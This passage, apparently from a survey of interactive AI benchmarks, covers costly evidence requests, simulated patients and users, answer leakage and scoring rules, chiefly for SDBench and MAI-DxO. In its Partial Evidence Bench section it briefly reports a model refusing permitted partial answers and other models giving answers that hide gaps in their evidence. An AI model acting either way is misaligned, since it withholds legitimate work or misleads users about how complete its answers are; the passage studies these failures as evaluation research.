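This is good evidence that single replies rarely reveal too much. It can't show that an invented result matches what the patient's test would have found, because nobody did the test. The gatekeeper also has access to the diagnosis when it invents a result. In the transcript, the agent named the cells that would prove Erdheim-Chester disease and the bone pattern that would strongly suggest it, and the invented biopsy and X-rays showed both. Real results are often less clear, so once an agent has chosen the right test, diagnosis may be easier in SDBench than in a hospital. But that would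 help physicians too, so it is a stronger reason to doubt the absolute scores than the comparisons.

Some later benchmarks went back to replying that a missing result is unavailable. The examination agent in *EvoClinician* (2026) answers "NOT AVAILABLE" and is instructed not to invent results. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the test in *Diagnosing Before the Answer* from real emergency visits. It gives the same reply but still charges the agent for the missing result. They acknowledge that the reply reveals what the treating team did not order.

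### Grading the diagnosis

Two doctors may describe the same disease in different words, so SDBench uses a second language model, OpenAI's o3, as a judge. The judge sees the full case and gives each diagnosis a score from 1 to 5, using a scale that physicians wrote:

- 5: the same as the published diagnosis, or a more specific version of it
- 4: the right disease with a detail missing or slightly wrong, so that treatment would hardly change
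- 3: the right general category, but with a serious error about the cause or site, for example
- 2: only a superficial resemblance, which would misdirect the investigation
- 1: completely wrong and likely to lead to harmful care

A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. The cut-off therefore depends on whether the patient would receive roughly the right treatment.

The judge, o3, also ran inside the most accurate agents, so it graded its own diagnoses. To check its grading, physicians graded 56 diagnoses from MAI-DxO and 56 from human participants. They disagreed with the judge about whether a diagnosis was correct in only five of the 112 cases, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict, so there is little sign that o3 favoured its own diagnoses. Such judges may often be too strict. Wu and colleagues use a similar five-point scale, and an early version of their judge scored diagnoses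 0.32 points lower on average than a physician did. Revising the scale and changing the model cut the difference to 0.03.

### What models and physicians scored

Nori and colleagues gave 15 models a short, plain prompt and ran them on all 304 cases. The most accurate model, o3, diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly and spent an average of $7,850 per case. GPT-4o diagnosed 49.3% correctly and spent an average of $2,745. Models that spent more tended to do better. The team attributes this to weaker models considering too few diseases, so they never ordered the tests that would have identified the right one.

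*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) offers a rough indication of how much of o3's lead came from the evidence it requested, using a much larger collection of cases from the same journal series. After the first event in each case, o3 had the right diagnosis somewhere on its list 27% of the time, compared with 24% for GPT-4o. Since the two models were close when they had little evidence, the 29-point difference on SDBench probably comes mostly from what o3 asked for and how it interpreted the replies.

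The plain prompt told models to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but it did not mention cost. The $7,850 figure is therefore what o3 spends when it isn't told to economise, and is little evidence of whether it can spend less.

For a human comparison, 21 physicians from the United States and Britain worked through cases in a chat window with the same gatekeeper. Seventeen were primary care doctors, four were hospital generalists, and their median experience was 12 years. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, which the team had kept hidden while developing its system. On average, each physician completed 36 cases and, per case, took 11.8 minutes, asked 6.6 questions, ordered 7.2 tests and spent $2,963. Their average accuracy was 19.9%, and the best physician reached 41%.

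The models' percentages are based on 304 cases and the physicians' on 56. The models did slightly better on those 56, so the larger set didn't give them an advantage. MAI-DxO with o3 diagnosed 47 of the 56 correctly (83.9%), at an average cost of $5,084. The physicians made one request at a time, whereas MAI-DxO could send up to five questions or three tests together. When the team restricted it to single requests, its accuracy stayed the same and its average cost fell to $3,991.

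### Five roles for one model

MAI-DxO stands for Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator. One language model plays five doctors who discuss each step:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate those diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it.
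- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would show the same thing, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to show much.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The panel then asks a question, orders a test or gives a diagnosis, which it may do only if its confidence is above a threshold. Its members do much of what BED-LLM does, using words instead of code, but nothing ensures that the model's probabilities are accurate.

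One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. With the plain prompt, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered expensive tests including a brain MRI and an EEG, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In MAI-DxO's first round, Dr. Hypothesis suggested that the patient might have been exposed to something toxic in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test for toxic alcohols supported this, and the panel reached the right diagnosis for $795. The deciding question was included in the $300 visit, so plain o3 could have asked it too, but it was pursuing antibiotic poisoning instead. Nori and colleagues found a similar pattern in other cases where the two disagreed, though they read only a selection of cases and did not report how often it occurred.

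With o3 and no budget, MAI-DxO was correct in 81.9% of the 304 cases at $4,735 per case. In the budgeted version, a separate model call estimates the price of each order and the total so far, and the panel can cancel tests that look too expensive. One configuration of this version was correct in 79.9% of cases at about $2,400 per case. The most accurate version was correct in 85.5% of cases at $7,184 per case. It has several panels work on the same case independently, and a further panel chooses among their diagnoses. The bill includes every panel's tests, with an allowance for duplicates.

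MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across all the models tested, with larger gains for weaker models. For o3, the increase from 78.6% to 81.9% was not statistically significant, but the cost saving was. Only the version with several panels made o3 significantly more accurate. The saving comes partly from telling the model that cost matters. Testing the plain prompt with one added sentence about cost would have shown how much.

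### Reading accuracy against cost

Nori and colleagues plot each agent's average cost per case on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis, so the best position is the top left.

| Agent | Cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, plain prompt | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
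| MAI-DxO without a budget | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

One agent dominates another if it is at least as accurate, costs no more, and is strictly better on at least one of these two measures. MAI-DxO with a budget dominates the physicians, GPT-4o and plain o3, so anyone who judges by accuracy and cost alone has no reason to choose any of those over it. The three versions of MAI-DxO do not dominate one another, because the more accurate versions cost more. The line through all the undominated points is called the Pareto frontier.

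The slope between two points on the frontier gives the price of additional accuracy. Moving from the budgeted version to several panels adds 5.6 percentage points and $4,788 per case:

$$\frac{7184 - 2396}{0.855 - 0.799} \approx 85{,}500.$$

Each extra correct diagnosis therefore costs about $85,500. For the version with several panels, the total bill divided by all correct diagnoses is only about $8,400, but the budgeted version would have diagnosed most of those patients correctly anyway. The higher figure is the relevant one for choosing between the two versions, and the extra spending is justified only if a correct diagnosis is worth at least that much to the patients concerned.

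Average cost per correct diagnosis can be even more misleading. *ActiveMedAgent* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this measure for GPT-4o on image-based puzzles from the same journal. When the model bought no evidence, it was correct only 20.7% of the time, but its cost per correct diagnosis was $0, which no agent that buys tests can beat.

The figure of $85,500 is also less certain than it looks, because the 5.6 points amount to only 17 of the 304 cases. If the difference had been ten cases, the price would have been about $146,000. Small differences also make it hard to judge the version without a budget, which reaches 81.9% accuracy. A hospital that used the budgeted version for half its patients and several panels for the rest could expect 82.7% for nearly the same money, $4,790 per case. But that 0.8-point difference is only two or three cases and could easily be luck.

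The graph also treats all wrong diagnoses alike. Wu and colleagues separately counted how often the models missed heart attacks, blood clots in the lungs and three other conditions that can kill within hours. Of the ten models they tested, Qwen3.8-27B had the highest average score, 3.33 out of 5, and the lowest median cost, $105 per case, but it missed 30.2% of the 139 dangerous cases. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 3.25, had a median cost of $374 and missed 24.5%. The first model is better on both axes of the graph, but an emergency department might still prefer the second because it missed eight fewer dangerous cases.

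### Doctors working alone and from memory

Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* presented these results to the public, and Nori and colleagues wrote that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as generalist physicians. The physicians could not use search engines, online reference works or language models. This rule was reasonable because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answers. But a doctor seeing one of these patients would normally look things up, ask colleagues and refer the patient to a specialist. The team acknowledges this, says that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of cases, and asks whether a whole hospital team would be a better comparison. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object to pitting AI against doctors at all, which they say is the wrong question for the future of healthcare.

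The fourfold difference is real for generalists who work alone, from memory, on cases that the journal selected because they were difficult. It may be much smaller elsewhere. Wu and colleagues had four emergency physicians in China diagnose chest pain, a complaint they see constantly. On 307 cases the physicians averaged 2.70 out of 5, while nine models ranged from 2.51 to 3.41. The physicians outscored three of the models but spent $613 per case, more than any of them. This comparison is also flawed, because the physicians read machine translations of American records, each worked on different patients, and the researchers removed some careless-looking answers. Even so, the best model scored about 26% higher than the physicians, far less than a fourfold difference.

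### Rare diseases and American prices

No patient in SDBench is healthy or has a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure how often an agent finds a disease that isn't there, and they say they don't know whether MAI-DxO's advantage extends to everyday medicine. An agent that always suspects a rare disease would do well on these cases but could do a lot of harm in a family practice.

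The test by Wu and colleagues partly fills the gap. It contains 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital, not selected for interesting diagnoses. The most common final diagnosis is "chest pain". The best model was correct in only about half of a 400-case sample, so common complaints are not necessarily easy to diagnose. Real records have gaps and contradictions that an author would tidy up in a teaching case, and sometimes the decisive evidence was never recorded. But Wu and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, and did not run MAI-DxO. They also included only patients admitted to the hospital, so the test still leaves out people whom doctors examined and sent home, among whom false alarms would be most common.

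Another objection is that the bills reflect one American health system. Nori and colleagues call their costs first-order approximations and point out that every agent faced the same prices. That makes the comparison fair, but the ranking could change under another price list. Halving every price would leave it the same, but if scans became cheap and biopsies expensive, an agent that relies on scans could overtake one that relies on biopsies. Wu and colleagues and *MedAction* (2026) use the published rates of Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Other researchers can check these rates more easily, but they are still American. The bills also leave out waiting time, pain and the risk of the procedure, so a biopsy and a scan at the same price count as equally burdensome.

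### MAI-DxO in other hands

The team that built the test also built MAI-DxO, the system that did best on it. To guard against tuning MAI-DxO to the test, the team finished the design before running it on the 56 held-out cases, where it kept its advantage. Most of these cases were published after the models' training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result. However, the held-out cases come from the same journal and use the same gatekeeper, judge and prices. They can show whether MAI-DxO fits particular cases too closely, but not whether it suits this kind of test unusually well.

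Nori and colleagues were still exploring a public release of SDBench when they published. In *GraphDx*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran MAI-DxO with three models on 200 cases adapted from medical exam questions and 200 from hospital records. Accuracy rose in one of the six combinations of model and case set, from 67.8% to 75.0% for DeepSeek-V3 on the exam cases, and fell in the other five. Llama 3.3 did worst, dropping from 50.3% to 30.8% on the hospital records. Costs rose in five of the six combinations, usually by more than half.

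These results conflict with the claim that MAI-DxO helps models of every family, but they don't refute the results with o3. Tan and colleagues were promoting a competing system, and they used somewhat weaker models than Nori and colleagues. They explain their results by saying that the five-role discussion requires a model that follows complicated instructions well. That would fit both sets of results, though Nori and colleagues reported their largest gains with weaker models.

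Ma and colleagues found a small benefit from MAI-DxO, which was correct on 61.0% of the image-based puzzles, compared with 59.0% for the plain agent from SDBench. They gave both systems the same model and cases, but matched every request to the nearest item on a short list of available evidence. Under that restriction, an agent gains little from thinking of an unusual question, such as whether a patient has drunk hand sanitizer. In *CDPR*, Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026) found little gain in accuracy from three other systems that have models deliberate over a diagnosis, though they did not test MAI-DxO.

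By late 2026, researchers were testing newer models on interactive cases from the same journal. *Hx2Dx* (2026) uses 1,000 of them, published between 1992 and June 2026. *TeleMedBench* (2026) uses 579 cases from the journal, the *BMJ* and a medical teaching collection. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall pass rate, 23.4%. That figure is not comparable with o3's earlier score of 78.6%, because *TeleMedBench* also grades how well the agent conducts the consultation and uses its tools. GPT-6 Astra came first overall without having the best score for clinical decisions.

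## Choosing what answers the agent's requests

The SDBench gatekeeper, which answers the agent's requests, is a language model with a case file. A responder can also be a list of results, a collection of documents or a set of equations. The choice determines which requests can get a useful reply and how an agent might reach the answer without making good requests.

### Five kinds of responder

The simplest way to answer the agent's requests is from a fixed record. In the example of the car that will not start, a mechanic takes a full set of readings on one real car, and a program looks up each request in that list. This suits cases that someone has already investigated thoroughly, but the program cannot answer a request for a measurement that nobody took.

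A language model could instead play the car's owner, working from a written history of the car. This suits tests of interviewing, because the model can handle a question in any wording. A searchable store of repair manuals and service records suits research tasks, where the facts are already written down and the hard part is finding and connecting them.

A hidden function is a rule in a program that the agent can't see. The agent might choose an engine speed, receive a charging voltage, and have to work out the formula that links them. This suits tests of experimental reasoning that require little knowledge of the subject. A simulator computes every reading from equations that describe a physical system, such as a battery, alternator and wiring. It suits tests with too many possible measurements to list, because it can supply readings its designer never thought of, such as the voltage with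 the headlights on. Its readings should also be consistent with one another because they come from the same equations.

| Responder | Cost to build | Repeatability | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed record | Low if the records exist, high if someone must take every reading | Exact | Gaps show what the original investigator chose not to check |
| Model playing a person | Low to start, higher once people audit the replies | Varies between runs and between models | It volunteers too much or makes things up |
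| Document store | Low for the live web, moderate for a frozen copy | Exact only if frozen | A shortcut leads straight to the answer |
| Hidden function | Low | Exact if the designer fixes any random noise | The agent guesses a familiar formula after a few readings |
| Physical simulator | High | Usually exact | Simplified equations give readings that a real system would not |

Designers can combine these, and the safest way is often to keep the facts in a structured record and use a model only to interpret questions and phrase replies. The simulated patient in *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) works roughly this way, looking up each answer in the labelled fields of a profile. Three annotators checked all 265 of its replies in 45 conversations and found that two (0.75%) contradicted the profile.

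### AgentClinic's simulated patients

AgentClinic divides the responder's work between language models. One plays the patient and receives the symptoms and history but not the diagnosis. Another reports examination findings and test results. A separate moderator judges the final diagnosis. The doctor agent usually has 20 turns, and each question or test uses one.

In the version that Schmidgall and colleagues published in 2026, GPT-4 as the doctor diagnosed 52% of the exam-based cases correctly when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% when GPT-3.5 did, and 46% when the open model Mixtral did. GPT-3.5 patients may have given the doctor less useful answers. In the transcripts, when the doctor asked about recent infections, one GPT-4 patient mentioned a couple of colds and a stomach bug, whereas GPT-3.5 patients more often just repeated the doctor's question as a denial. But the score with the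 GPT-4 patient has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

Schmidgall and colleagues also reviewed a sample of the conversations by hand. The doctor agent obtained 67% of the relevant information on average, with 72% in the cases it diagnosed correctly and 63% in those it got wrong. They conclude that more complete information is a key factor in accurate diagnosis. That is plausible, but a nine-point difference is modest, and some cases may be easier both to investigate and to diagnose.

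Some information was missing because the responder left it out. Clinicians who rated 20 of the conversations noticed that the model reporting test results sometimes returned only part of a blood count, or omitted the clotting factors that the doctor had ordered. The scores don't distinguish an agent that orders the right test but doesn't get the result from one that never orders the test.

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* reused AgentClinic with the small model GPT-4o-mini as patient, test reporter and judge, on the grounds that these roles are simpler. This saves money but makes the scores hard to compare with AgentClinic's original ones.

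### Replies that say too much

If a simulated patient answers "How are you feeling?" with its whole case history, the agent doesn't need to ask good questions. *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviewing, prevents this by first looking for an item in the patient's profile that matches the question, then writing the reply. If nothing matches, the patient expresses uncertainty or denies having the symptom, and reveals nothing else. A designer can check whether a patient reveals too much by asking one vague question and counting the hidden facts in the reply.

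Missing results can also hint at the diagnosis, as Nori and colleagues found before they let their gatekeeper invent findings. If a hospital record contains a lung scan but no heart tracing, the doctors probably suspected a lung problem. One way to measure this leak is to give a model only the names of the tests that have recorded results and see how often it guesses the diagnosis.

A responder that invents results and knows the diagnosis may make every result point to it. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) tested this in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, using records of 27,489 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital. They trained a statistical model to predict diagnoses from real laboratory results, then applied it to results that language models had invented with and without knowing the diagnosis. Knowing the diagnosis made a difference of at most 1.4 percentage points. Gatekeepers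 modelled on the one in SDBench retained only 16% to 62% of the diagnostic signal in real results, so the results they invented were, if anything, too vague.

This weakens the suspicion that SDBench's invented findings made diagnosis easier, but doesn't remove it. Zhu and colleagues used smaller open models as gatekeepers and looked only at laboratory values. A biopsy report is much closer to a diagnosis than a blood count is, and the invented biopsy in the published SDBench transcript was very clear. In an exploratory analysis, Zhu and colleagues also found signs that gatekeepers can raise the scores of agents that rely on laboratory results.

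### Openings that contain the answer

Zhu and colleagues found a much larger leak in the text that the agent reads first. Benchmark builders often have a model write this text from the hospital's discharge notes, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. Four models were asked to choose each patient's diagnosis from 50 groups. For the same patients, they were right 25.4% of the time when given what the hospital had recorded on arrival and the patient's earlier medical history, 39.7% when given a benchmark-style summary, and 45.3% when given the history from the discharge notes.

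Builders usually guard against this leak by rejecting summaries that name the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues had already done that, and deleting all remaining diagnostic terms did not narrow the gap. Other words still pointed to the answer, such as "melena", the black stools that bleeding in the gut produces. The 14-point gap is an upper limit on the leak, because a doctor would have questioned the patient on arrival and the database doesn't contain those conversations. Six agents that could order tests also scored higher with the summaries, but their ranking barely changed, so here too the fault inflates absolute scores more than it distorts comparisons.

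In research tasks, the question may contain the route to its answer. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) gives the example "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?", which an agent can answer by looking up each relation in turn. Other questions describe the answer in so much detail that the agent can filter candidates until one fits. Questions in the paper's own benchmark, WebDetective, give no such hints. For example, the agent has to name the father of Kane Cornes, an Australian footballer. The answer is Graham Cornes, but the agent works in an altered copy of Wikipedia that doesn't link the two directly. It has to discover that Kane has a brother, Chad, that Chad has a stepmother, Nicole, and that Nicole's husband is Graham. The altered copy masks each name until the agent has visited the page before it in the chain.

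Qwen3-235B, a strong open model, screened the questions. A question passed only if the model failed it without evidence, answered it correctly with all the evidence, and failed it again whenever any one piece was missing. Reviewers then checked the surviving questions by hand, which left 200. The first two checks are useful in any test with hidden evidence. If a model can answer without asking, the test doesn't measure its requests, and if it can't answer even with all the evidence, its failure in the interactive version is a poor measure of them. The third check confirms that every piece of evidence is needed.

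The best of 25 models, OpenAI's o3-Pro, answered 56.0% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 50.5%. GPT-5 had found or already knew enough to answer 79% of the questions, so it often failed even when it had the necessary facts. The screening is only as reliable as the model that did it. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had enough knowledge for only 16% of the questions by the benchmark's measure but answered 24% correctly, so it must have guessed or remembered some answers in ways that the measure missed. The masking also makes the test less realistic, since on the real web an agent could find the footballer's father with one search.

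### Evidence the agent may not see

A responder may also refuse a request because the agent lacks permission. An agent working for a company might be able to read the sales files but not the lawyers' files. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests whether the agent then admits that its answer is incomplete. Its 72 tasks cover company purchases, audits and security incidents. Each task has six short synthetic documents, and in most tasks there is an important one that the agent isn't allowed to read.

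In one task, the visible documents suggest that a deal can proceed with caution, but a restricted memo describes an uninsured liability that should stop it. The agent can't know about the liability, but a visible tracker shows that restricted material is missing. The agent should therefore withhold its recommendation and report that it has not seen the liability annex. Tallam calls an answer unsafe if it looks complete and doesn't correctly report the gap. A simple program that always answers from the visible documents gave unsafe answers in every task where the evidence was incomplete.

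Language models did better. In the 21 incomplete tasks about company purchases, Claude Haiku gave unsafe answers in six (28.6%), GPT-4o in one (4.8%), and three other models in none. In the security incidents, Haiku made the opposite mistake, refusing 21.4% of the time when the rules allowed a partial answer. Tallam treats the comparisons between companies' models as exploratory, partly because the models did not all run through the same interface.

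A responder should give one reply when a document doesn't exist and a different one when the agent lacks permission to see it. If a search tool silently leaves out restricted files, the agent can't report the gap correctly.

### Answers the model already knows

A model can sometimes answer without asking because it saw the case in training. AgentClinic's cases come partly from a public set of exam questions, and Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models may have trained on it. They argue that the interactive format reduces the advantage. That may be true for a model that remembers only the wording of a question, but a model that remembers the diagnosis can immediately request the test that confirms it and so appear to be very good at investigating.

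Running the agent without any requests exposes the most basic form of this problem, in which the agent can solve a case without asking for evidence. The situation puzzles of Yue and colleagues passed that check, since no model solved any of them from the story alone. When a model does well without asking, either the opening reveals the answer or the model remembers the case. Comparing results on cases published before and after the model's training ended can help separate the two, because a revealing opening helps with both sets, while memory helps only with the earlier one.

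An agent that can search the live web has a second way to find leaked answers. In *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, Dammu (2026) searched for the questions and answers of five public question sets in C4, a large collection of web text of the kind that developers train models on, and in the first three pages of web search results. Between 2.6% and 5.0% of the questions appeared with their answers in C4, and between 1.5% and 9.2% did in the search results, where the pages with answers tended to be near the top. One of these pages was a research paper that reproduced a test question and its answer word for word. Blocking websites helps little, because the leaks also appear on sites that a search agent has good reason to use, such as Wikipedia and GitHub.

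Dammu considers these rates lower bounds because the method misses paraphrases. But the method may also count some pages that are not leaks. One of the examples is an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article that answers a question about the shortest war in history, which is the kind of page a search agent is supposed to find. A frozen document store prevents leaks through search, but preventing leaks through training requires new cases or changed ones, such as a simulator with altered physical laws.

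### Auditing replies and swapping the model

Even a responder that reveals nothing it shouldn't may contradict its own case. Auditors usually compare its replies with the source record, but some count errors per conversation and others per reply. In *VeriSim* (2026), which simulates patients who communicate badly, two people found no invented symptoms or other contradictions in 93.3% of the conversations they checked. *MIND* (2026), a system for psychiatric consultations, reports that 3.1% of its standard simulated patient's replies mentioned a symptom that was not in the profile. At that rate, nearly half of all 20-reply conversations would contain at least one invented symptom if the errors were independent, so the lower figure does not mean that *MIND*'s patient is more consistent than *VeriSim*'s.

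An audit also needs to consider what the designer intended. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) simulates family-practice patients, some of them designed to be vague or disoriented. Two senior physicians judged 32 conversations, checking whether each reply matched the record, whether a real patient could have said it, and whether the patient stayed in character throughout. Without the last check, an auditor could mistake intended vagueness or disorientation for an error.

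Swapping the responder's model shows whether a result depends on that model. *MIND*'s advantage over a rival system stayed between 8.5 and 8.9 points when other models played the patient. Absolute scores can be less stable. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the shopping tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a language model plays the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A swap can't show which of the two is more like a real customer, because all the models may differ from people in the same way.

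### Simulated people and real ones

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomized study led by the University of Oxford, offers the clearest medical comparison. In it, 1,298 people in Britain read scenarios about everyday health problems, then had to name relevant conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants.

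| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users consulting a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the course of action no better than the control group, and were worse at naming conditions. The simulated users did much better than real ones, and their results varied far less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated users' ten attempts at choosing a course of action were all correct or all incorrect. The simulated users' success at naming conditions in a given scenario also did not predict how well people would do, although 30 combinations are too few to rule out a weak relationship.

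Missing evidence explains only part of the fall from 94.9% to under 34.5%. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with people, so roughly 26 points were lost because the model had incomplete information or misread what it had. At least 34 more were lost because people left the right suggestion out of their own answers. SDBench and AgentClinic take the diagnosis from the agent, so they would not measure this second loss. The first loss is closer to what they measure. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person added more later, sometimes because the model asked. The models were from 2024 and had no special instructions to interview people, so newer or better-prompted ones might ask more.

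Customer service shows a similar difference with a newer agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated customers work through the same 165 τ-bench tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most general-purpose models as customers, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers left it less to find out by asking, because they tend to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, whereas a real customer may just ask for help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

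Making the simulation realistic is hard. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions to reflect these findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people than it did with real customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to follow complicated role instructions. The success rates also depend on an automatic check of the final database, and people thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check.

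Simulated customers can give an agent roughly the right average success rate while making some tasks too hard and others too easy. Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 shopping tasks, chosen so that GPT-4o's success rate with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. Its average with simulated customers was therefore 50%, close to the 45.2% it achieved with Americans. But with Americans it succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Some of this mismatch would have appeared even with a perfect simulation, because five runs per task are too few to measure difficulty well. The agent also succeeded 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American English and 50.6% with speakers of standard American English,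 a difference that testing with a single simulated customer could not have revealed.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents holds. Many tests with priced requests could involve people even less, because the designer needs them only for questions that a person would answer. A voltage or a blood count doesn't depend on how talkative the car's owner or the patient is.

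## Setting prices and budgets

An agent's choice of requests affects its score only if requests cost something. A designer can cap total spending, subtract a fee per request from the score, multiply the score by a discount for each request, or report accuracy and cost side by side. These rules reward different behaviour, so which of two agents ranks higher can depend on the rule.

### Four ways to charge

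Under a hard cap, an agent gains nothing from unspent budget, so it should keep making requests as long as they might help and it can afford them. A cap is easy to explain, and the designer doesn't have to decide how much a correct answer is worth.

With a fee, the designer has to decide how much to charge for a request relative to the reward for a correct answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each request deducts 0.03, a request raises the expected score when it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 3 percentage points. The fee applies whether or not the final answer is right, so an agent also has a reason to give up on a hopeless case.

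With a discount, each request multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor below 1, as in the game with three boxes, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Whether a request is worthwhile therefore depends on the proportion by which it raises the agent's chance of being correct. Suppose one request would raise that chance from 20% to 22%, and another from 90% to 94%. With a 5% discount, the agent should make the first request, because $0.95 \times 0.22 = 0.209$, which is above 0.20, but not the second, because $0.95 \times 0.94 = 0.893$, which is below 0.90. A fee of 0.03 reverses both choices. A discount therefore encourages agents to keep asking when they are likely to fail, because it takes little from an expected reward that is already small.

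The two rules also differ on failed runs, where a fee lowers the score and a discount does not. For example, two agents might each be right half the time. The first makes 2 requests in the runs it gets right and 10 in the runs it gets wrong, and the second does the reverse. With a fee of 0.01 per request, both score 0.44. With a 5% discount per request, the first scores 0.45 and the second scores 0.30.

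The size of the charge matters as well as its form. Suppose agent A is right 70% of the time and always makes 4 requests, while agent B is right 80% of the time and always makes 10.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10 requests | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Fee of 0.01 per request | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Fee of 0.02 per request | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Discount of 1% per request | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Discount of 5% per request | 0.57 | 0.48 |

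Agent B wins with a fee of 0.01 and agent A wins with a 5% discount, largely because the discount is a much larger penalty. It takes 0.035 off agent A's expected score for the first request alone. The order changes at a fee of about 0.017 or a discount of about 2.2%, so under either rule, the size of the penalty determines which agent wins.

Reporting accuracy and cost side by side, as Nori and colleagues did with their hospital bills, lets readers decide how to weigh one against the other. Agent B is more accurate than the other agent but uses 60 more requests for each additional correct answer. The drawback is that this approach may not produce a single winner. A designer who wants one can still publish the accuracy and cost of every run so that others can apply their own prices. Averages are not enough for this, because a discount depends on which runs used the most requests.

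### A fixed number of questions or observations

Yue and colleagues compared models by the share of situation puzzles they solved within a hard cap of 20 rounds, and also varied the cap. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the six models, solved 17.4% with 5 rounds and 30.4% with 20. GPT-5 mini, with 20 rounds, solved no more than Gemini did with 5. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Max did badly at every cap, so extra rounds mainly helped models that could use the replies.

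The same study reports the average number of rounds in successful runs, which can be a misleading measure of efficiency. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3 Max averaged 5.2 rounds when it succeeded but solved only 46.2% of the problems, while Grok 4.1 Fast averaged about 8 or 9 and solved 76.9%. A model that solves only easy problems will look efficient because the average excludes problems on which it ran out of rounds.

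In *Gravity-Bench-v1*, Koblischke, Jang and colleagues (2025) cap the number of observations instead. The agent studies two simulated stars orbiting each other and may ask for their positions at up to 100 moments of its choice. It then answers questions about, for example, the stars' masses or top speed. In a few simulations, gravity follows an altered law or a drag force slows the stars. The observations contain no errors, each counts equally toward the cap, and the agent may go back to an earlier moment.

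The agents left most of this allowance unused, although they gained nothing by saving it. OpenAI's o4-mini made 33 observations on average and solved 49.4% of the tasks, while GPT-4o made 12 and solved 15.5%. Koblischke and colleagues found that the models tended to stop once they had a plausible answer, without checking it. When o4-mini received the full table of positions, it solved 73.9%. The full table may help more than these scores suggest, because answers based on it had to be within 5% of the truth, while answers based on limited observations could be off by up to 70% on the hardest tasks.

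How an agent used its observations could matter more than how many it made. To find a star's top speed, an agent has to observe the short part of the orbit where the two stars are closest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried this twice with 40 observations. In one run, it sampled the whole orbit, noted when the star was fastest and then looked more closely around that time. Its answer was within 2% of the correct value. In the other run, it lost track of the fastest moments, searched the wrong part of the orbit and was 45% off.

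### MAD Physics: paying for precision

Scientific instruments often offer a choice between cheap, rough readings and expensive, precise ones. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bennani and colleagues (2026), in *MAD Physics*, built a benchmark that puts a price on this choice. The agent spends a budget on measuring a simulated system, then has to predict how the system will behave later. There are three systems:

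- a few bodies that attract one another and bounce around inside a box
- a fluid in which two streams flow past each other in opposite directions
- two quantum particles in a box

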